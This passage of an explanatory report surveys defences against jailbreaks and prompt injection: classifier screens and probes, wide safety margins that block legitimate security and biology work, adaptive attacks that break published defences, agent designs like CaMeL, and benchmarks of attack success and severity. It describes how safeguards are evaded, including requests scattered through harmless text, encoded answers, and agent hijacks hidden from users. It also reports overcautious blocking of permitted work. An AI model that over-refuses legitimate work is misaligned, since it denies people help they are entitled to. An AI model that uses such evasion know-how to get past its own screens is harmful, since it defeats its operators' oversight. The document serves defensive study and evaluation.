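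That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, this time screening only for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

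The 3,000 hours of attacks thus tested one system, while the low refusal rate was measured on another. A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test of whether a practical version could withstand attacks. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports the results. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. None got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

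Participants could check with an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally respond to new attacks. These conditions favoured the attackers, but the demonstration still showed that the system could be broken.

#### The successor

Further tests found two weaknesses in screening prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such attacks also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on hard science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues added two of these attacks. The drop varied so much that they expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

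An exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It worked better but cost 50% more to run, so a cheaper screen was added in front of it. This screen can be allowed many false alarms because it passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier instead of refusing them.

In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway:

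p(harmful) = σ(w · v + b).

Here v is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The probe's errors are more independent of the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors are of each other, and a second screen needs that independence to be useful.

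| System | Cost of the screens, first version = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

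The evidence for greater security is weaker because it rests on only a few successful attacks. If the final system had the same rate of serious weaknesses as the first, testers would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

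Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different measurements. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and from that baseline the rate fell by about a third.

### The safety margin for Claude Fable 5

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it made the margin for cybersecurity much larger than for any earlier model. It reasoned that the larger margin would let everyone use the model's other abilities without waiting for better classifiers.

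The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the threshold reaches material that is blocked only as a precaution, not the dangerous material beyond it.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known good users |
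| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from errors |

The library's consultant wants to know how an intruder could get into the network, so her work falls in the high-risk category even though her contract makes it legitimate. The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do. If a competitor releases a better model, the same request could move from high to low risk.

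#### Whom the margin inconveniences

Security professionals were the first to notice the false positives. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, an Italian news article from the week of the launch, reports complaints from several of them. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team wrote that the model refused anything even loosely connected to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the screen was reacting to keywords. The screen is a trained classifier, but a classifier with a wide enough margin can block prompts as indiscriminately as a keyword list. Anthropic replied that it had set the filters conservatively on purpose and would narrow them.

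Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed no unusual ability, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

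Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution and new training data reduced the blocks by about 85% in August. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still not useful for professional biology research or drug development.

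A blocked user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. This is gentler than a refusal if the user knows about it. At launch, users weren't told when the screen for research on advanced AI had switched them to weaker help, so they couldn't tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could give. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong tradeoff, apologised and made the switch visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

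Switching also complicates outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0% measures the product the public could use, not either model alone. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much performance users lost when their tasks were diverted.

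### Defences that pass fixed tests

Researchers often test a new defence on a published collection of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker, however, can study the defence and revise the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

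| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |
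| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed version of the same test. Attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every case. An automated test that finds no weakness is therefore not enough to show that a defence is secure.

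The study tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, deliberately setting aside how much computing and effort that would take. The automated attackers had ample computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the confidence score, which an outsider often can't. An attack that takes thousands of attempts is still a serious problem for a bank, but most people who attack the library's assistant will give up long before that. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

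Anthropic's tests of its classifiers come closer to this standard than fixed collections of prompts do, because Anthropic let people adapt their attacks for thousands of hours and told some of them how the system worked. It also measured how much effort the attacks took, which Nasr and colleagues did not. But Anthropic chose the questions, the rewards and the definition of success.

### When more training attacks gave less protection

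If fixed attacks are a poor test, they may also be poor training material. Developers commonly train agents on prompt injections found by an automated attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a more successful attacker often didn't provide better training.

They compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks, and each model then trained on the successful attacks by two methods. Supervised training had the model copy correct actions, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection. PISmith found more successful attacks on both models. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the worst result for each trained agent:

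| Model and training method | Training attacks, PISmith v RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked out of 40, PISmith v RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 v 4,282 | 19 v 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 v 1,671 | 11 v 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,783 v 1,671 | 8 v 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 7,132 v 4,282 | 5 v 6 |

The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four tests. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and for Llama the two collections were nearly the same size. The result therefore depends on the third difference, 19 tasks against 11, which is suggestive but could be luck with only 40 tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than an ordinary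 set of tasks would give.

According to He and colleagues, this happens because an automated attacker earns the most reward by repeating a trick that works. Both programs try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so a program can satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. The agent may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the others.

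To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and turned the descriptions into lists of numbers. They then looked for a small set of basic strategies that could reconstruct all the descriptions, by minimising

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

X holds the descriptions, D the basic strategies, and Γ the amount of each strategy in each description. The second term favours explanations that use few strategies. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in D explained attacks from another source. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith also stopped improving after the first rounds. This fits the explanation, although nobody has compared the scores with human judgement.

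The team's own attacker gets an additional reward of 1 − E for a successful attack, where E measures how well the strategies already found explain that attack, so a reworded old trick gets almost no extra reward. Its collection eventually reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. Against agents trained on that collection, attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The researchers also changed the training method, so the improvement isn't all due to variety. The attackers relied on a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker may do better.

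Training can make an agent more secure but less useful. With no attack present, Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% to 16% after supervised training on either of the original collections. It may have learned to stop whenever data contained a command. With the new method, Qwen completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62% it completed before.

### Defences that don't have to recognise an attack

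Screens and training both depend on a learned judgement about the text. A developer can also design an agent so that an undetected attack has little effect.

#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025 to protect agents against indirect injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which divide the work so that no model both reads a stranger's text and decides what to do. Suppose a librarian asks an agent to send the reading group's new meeting date to the group's organiser:

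1. A planning model reads only the librarian's request. It writes a plan: open the group's latest email, extract the date, look up the organiser in the library's contacts, and send the date to that address.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. The date came from an outside email and the address from the contacts.
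4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the library's rules. One rule might be that messages can go only to addresses from the contacts or from the librarian.

If the email contains an order to send the membership list to a stranger, the planning model never receives it, so the plan has no step that would carry it out. If the librarian had asked the agent to reply to an address given in the email, the interpreter would stop the message under the same rule. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right.

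Pramod and colleagues distinguish attacks on an agent's control flow, which change its task, from attacks on its data flow, which corrupt its information without changing the task. CaMeL protects the control flow and limits where information can go, but it can't ensure that the information is true, so an attacker can still supply a false date.

The design also rules out some useful work. The planning model has to choose the steps before the data is read, so it can't make a detailed plan for "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write rules that block theft without blocking ordinary business.

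Sources disagree on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that it stopped nearly all injections in the AgentDojo tests with comparable task performance. In one of He and colleagues' attack tests, an agent with CaMeL finished only 33.81% of the users' tasks, while the agent they trained finished 58.10%. He and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which may be poor at writing a complete plan in advance. With PromptGuard, a detector, the agent finished only 16.19% of the tasks, because PromptGuard discards the whole email when it flags one, including the part the user needed.

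#### Least privilege and human confirmation

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security: give each program only the access its job requires. An assistant that books the library's meeting rooms needs to write to the room calendar. It doesn't need the staff diary or the members' addresses, and its access to the calendar can end when the booking is made. The drawback is that somebody has to work out these needs in advance, and people often buy a general assistant to avoid that work.

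When an agent needs a dangerous power, the software can make it wait for a person's approval. This works only if the person reads the request. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, a librarian will probably have approved thousands of others before it arrives, and she may have long since stopped reading them. It makes sense to require approval only for rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending files outside the library.

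Ordinary software should also write the confirmation message, showing the real recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model could describe the theft of a membership list as a routine reply. Even an accurate message may not help if the librarian doesn't know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the organiser.

#### Verified access

Verification lets a developer set different thresholds for different people. Attackers are presumably rarer among vetted biologists than among the general public, and needless blocks hinder biologists more, so a less cautious screen can be better for them. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology. It also released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer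 safeguards.

Such programmes restore some of the usefulness lost to a wide safety margin, but only for people who can prove who they are. An independent researcher or a student may have no employer to vouch for them and so remain subject to the stricter screening. Verification also makes an account worth stealing, because the thief gets the looser safeguards too.

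## How often attacks succeed and how serious they are

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets that somebody breaks within a set number of attempts. The same test can give very different results depending on which is used. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, once had people attack 50 agents. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. These figures can both be true if somebody eventually broke every agent but most chats produced no violation.

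### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 2.8% of attempts worked. The rates for individual models ran from 0.3% to 11.4%. The formula turns these three rates into:

| Per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 25 | Within 100 |
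|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4% | 7% | 26% |
| 2.8% | 35% | 51% | 94% |
| 11.4% | 84% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A failure rate of only 2.8% would still give an attacker an even chance of succeeding within 25 attempts, which may take less than an hour.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that attempts are independent. Suppose a tester has 100 scenarios, of which two always break the model and 98 never do. The average success rate is 2% on the first attempt and still 2% after 25 attempts at each scenario. If every scenario had its own 2% chance on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would be 40%. For a given average, differences between scenarios always make the result lower than the formula gives, because extra attempts add little where success is already likely. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the success rate.

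Figures from Anthropic show the size of the gap. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that indirect injections against Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The formula predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, and the formula predicts 7.2%. Rounding alone can't explain either difference.

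Attempts in the November contest were much further from independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent a few hundred messages would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Many participants probably sent few messages, and the rest clearly differed in skill. The 51% chance of success within 25 attempts therefore doesn't apply to either a beginner or an expert.

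In that contest, each user message also counts as one attempt. Someone who sends nine messages to set up an attack and succeeds with the tenth therefore has a success rate of 10%, which would be 100% if each conversation counted as one attempt.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Someone has to read each answer and decide whether the attack achieved its aim. When there are millions of answers, another language model normally does this, and the models used as judges disagree widely.

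Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreak prompts, leaving out those with an obvious refusal. People labelled an answer as a success only if it understood the harmful question and answered it completely. The researchers then gave the same answers to judges from earlier jailbreak studies. Converted from their reported precision and recall, the results for some of them were:

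| Judge | Answers counted as successful | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29% |
| PastTense | 42% | 69% |
| HarmBench | 34% | 80% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 81% |
| I-FSJ | 0% | 78% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97% |

One set of answers could thus support a published success rate of anything from 0% to 92%. Agreement with human verdicts is a poor guide to a judge's quality here too. I-FSJ's judge marked every answer as a failure, which matched the human verdicts 78% of the time because 78% of the answers were failures.

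JailbreakRadar's judge tends to accept any answer with a willing tone. A jailbreak often asks for a story or a strange format, and the model may cheerfully write pages that contain nothing the attacker wanted. JailMeter deals with this by cutting the answer into pieces and keeping only those that bear on the original question. It scores each selection as

relevance − β × (1 − conciseness),

where β sets the penalty for padding. It revises the selection until the score stops improving, and only then judges what is left. The final judging step alone agreed with people 88% of the time, so the filtering accounts for much of the advantage.

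The table exaggerates the problem somewhat. A full test includes plain refusals, which most judges recognise, so the judges' overall rates would be closer together. Huang and colleagues also chose the definition of success, labelled the answers and built the judge that did best. A researcher who counts half a dangerous recipe as a success would reasonably label some answers differently.

A strict definition of a successful attack can make a less capable model look more secure. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often against small models than against large ones because the small models couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and produced something useless.

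### Which attacks and which system

A tester can use a fixed set of attacks or let attackers adapt to the model. Fixed attacks take little effort to run, and their scores are comparable because every model faces the same ones. Zou objects that they create a false sense of security, because a model that withstands them may still fail against adaptive attacks, as published defences did when Nasr and colleagues tested them. Contests avoid this problem by letting attackers adapt, but their results are harder to compare because the participants, prizes and time limits differ.

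The tester also has to decide whether to attack the model alone or the product with its safeguards. In the browser tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and never against the product with its safeguards. Not all developers make the same choice or use the same tests. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic had reported results from an outside benchmark, an automated attack tool and its own browser test, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connectors. Meta had published no such document for a closed model.

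Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without safety filters, so testing it that way fairly reflects what a malicious user faces. The same test overstates how often attacks would succeed against a business that runs the model behind good filters of its own.

### Current measurements

#### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. For indirect injection, the score is the share of cases in which an attacker takes control within 15 attacks. iAfrica, relying on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the best and worst results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds Kimi K3.1 Pro:

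| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than closed ones.

The highest success rate in the table is 41 times the lowest, but that ratio depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 17% per attempt, and 2.3% would mean about 0.16%, so the per-attempt rates would differ by a factor of more than 100. With enough attempts, both overall success rates would approach 100% and their ratio would approach one.

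Other benchmarks in the tracker measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, 1.4% of the time on chemical requests and 2.9% on biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. According to iAfrica, these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so single-attempt scores overstate their strength.

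The attacks come mostly from Gray Swan's contests. In the newest, which ran from 16 to 27 November, 157,308 attacks succeeded. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest. In an earlier contest, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model. The paper about that contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

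Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes, and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on injection, which doesn't suggest favouritism. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't check whether the items are any good.

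#### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the price of an attack instead of its success rate. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. On models available in July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced attacker had put together.

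They used 360 harmful requests across five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, they tested each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only on those that did well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
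|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok, and one in 56 on Gemini. The expert's combinations worked far more often, but mostly against the same weak points. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost for Grok fell to $24.

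Unlike the other two figures, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for that money. It reflects how long the search went on, so it would rise if FAR.AI tested another thousand combinations without success, even if the models hadn't changed. The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, says they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

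The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check against 600 human labels, the automatic judge mislabeled 2.3% of failures as successes and 23.6% of successes as failures. If that second error rate were the same for every jailbreak, one that worked every time would score about 76%, just above the threshold, and one that worked on 90% of requests would usually score below it.

FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to its target, because they cost too much to run on this scale. This omission matters most for the two models for which it found no universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which one of the FAR.AI researchers co-wrote, reports that a universal jailbreak has got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The result in the table is sound for the attacks tested, but it doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists.

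FAR.AI concludes from the uneven results that an attacker refused by one model can go to another, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards determines how well everyone is protected. This is convincing when several models could answer a request equally well, but less so when only the most capable model could answer it.

#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five evaluations. One tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques, and another is based on OR-Bench, the collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The final score is a weighted average that gives more weight to the share of harmful requests a model refuses but also includes the share of harmless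 ones it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and areas such as data privacy, where it depends on context. For example, whether an assistant should give someone a colleague's home address depends on who is asking and what the colleague has agreed to, so a test that gives the model only the question can't mark its response right or wrong.

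This makes the scores more reliable but less useful for many operators. The requests that cause the most trouble, like the security consultant's, have two legitimate readings. The index also doesn't yet cover tool misuse or extraction of a model's safety policy, though both are planned. A library could choose the top-ranked model and still not know whether it would keep a door code private.

Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and many other companies, including Gray Swan, supported it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models without screens, so its comparison of the two groups includes the effect of the closed models' screens.

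#### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, measures how far a model's safety falls under attack:

resilience gap = safety score on ordinary prompts − safety score on jailbreak prompts.

The same automatic judge scores both halves of the comparison, so a judge that is consistently a little too strict or too lenient has little effect on the gap between them. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Thirty-five of the 39 text models dropped to a lower safety grade.

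These results date from before 2026, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports them without naming the models, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a product. A February update, MLCommons (2026), still listed basic work to be done, such as attack programs that others can run and check.

The gap between a model's safety scores before and after an attack is a good measure of the attack's effect, but a poor measure of which model is safer. Suppose one model's score falls from 95 to 80 and another's falls from 60 to 55. The second model's gap is a third as large, yet that model is much less safe both before and after the attack.

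### Why the rankings disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol looks secure or insecure depending on where one reads about it:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, known injections in tool results | None succeeded |
| OpenAI, newer indirect injections | 3.77% succeeded |
| Anthropic's figures, indirect injection, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% succeeded |
| FAR.AI, fixed jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak |

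These results don't contradict each other. The first three concern indirect injection, but they use different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts. The last concerns a user who wants dangerous information, so a good result there doesn't show that a model will resist instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

Companies also choose which tests to publish. In the figures that Schneier on Security quotes, Claude Opus 5 did best at 2.0%, and the best model from any other company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%. These figures may well be accurate, since the two biggest differences between models are too large for small changes in method to explain. But Anthropic is comparing its own product with its competitors', and a competitor would probably have picked a different test.

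Two models from the same company can rank differently depending on the test. On that benchmark, Opus 5 was more secure than the smaller Sonnet 5, which attackers hijacked 5.9% of the time. In Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the more secure model. Calling either one "more resistant to injection" is therefore too broad.

Another reason is that the tests were months apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests in July, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first for resisting injections in December. Google may have improved its safeguards a great deal, or its models may always have been better at resisting injections than jailbreaks. The two results can't show which is true, because they involve different models and different kinds of attack.

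*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes similar confusion among outsiders about how hard jailbreaking is, because it looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in company papers. Someone posting on social media needs only one success and doesn't report the failed attempts.

The results agree most at the extremes. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last in both the November contest and the injection benchmark, so an operator has good reason not to give it a stranger's email and a powerful tool at the same time. Small differences near the top mean much less, so the library would do better to choose between Argon (2.3%) and Carbon (2.5%) on price and put its effort into permissions.

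### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Every success counts the same in these rates, whether the attacker gets a rude joke or a working cyberattack. In June 2026, a leading model came off the market because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was.

After Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the US government responded with export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, and Anthropic suspended the model. It was back by early July. Sources differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, probably because they count the first or last day differently.

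People disagreed about how useful the technique was to an attacker, but nobody seems to have disputed that it worked. Anthropic thought it was of little use because weaker models could find the same flaws, and AI Frontiers likewise calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

The government's reaction is still understandable. A bypass that works on easy flaws shows that a safeguard has failed, and outsiders can't immediately tell what else will get through. Anthropic knew more about the model, but it also had a commercial interest in getting it back on sale. The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, which Anthropic gave as its reason for proposing one when the model returned.

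### Two scales for severity

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). CJS is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software and decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on CJS.

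In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors, which correspond closely to the four in Anthropic's draft:

| Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | What can an attacker do now that he couldn't do before? |
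| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | How wide a range of tasks does it open up? |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | How much work is it to use the technique? |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | How easily could someone else find it? |

Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor would proceed like this:

1. Score the capability gain, up to a maximum of 4 for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds one up. If the score is zero, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0, "informational".
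2. Score the other three factors and add up all four. The total determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, or critical.
3. Raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon. The assessor may never lower it.

Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, so two jailbreaks at CJS-2 should together be less serious than one at CJS-4.

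Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting but produces an attack no human specialist could write scores high on gain and low on ease. One that anyone can paste into a chatbot, but that returns only material from a beginner's textbook, scores low on gain and high on ease.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's version as a CVSS-style rating system. The Forum calls it an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

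#### The same output at two dates

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that attackers have at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into systems that nobody knew to protect.

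If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell again, with the same output as in the earlier case, the attacker gains nothing because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The score for capability gain is zero, so the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This is a sensible way to measure harm, and it prevents alarm over a model that repeats public information. It also means a severity rating needs a date, because a jailbreak that deserved an emergency response one year may not be worth reporting the next. Readers can't use an old list of ratings to compare models from different years.

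#### Problems with the scales

The hardest problem is judging what a jailbreak can do beyond the examples an assessor sees. A researcher who wants to demonstrate one responsibly will probably have the model find a known flaw, which scores zero under the Log4Shell rule. To prove a large gain, she would have to make the model find a serious unknown flaw, which is what the safeguards exist to prevent. The same uncertainty lay behind the Fable 5 dispute, and the scale doesn't remove it. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the jailbreak that led to its model being taken off the market would have scored CJS-0 under Anthropic's proposal.

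That doesn't make the proposal self-serving, and one of the companies drafting it is Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak. But developers wrote both scales and have an interest in low ratings, so an independent assessor would make the result easier to trust.

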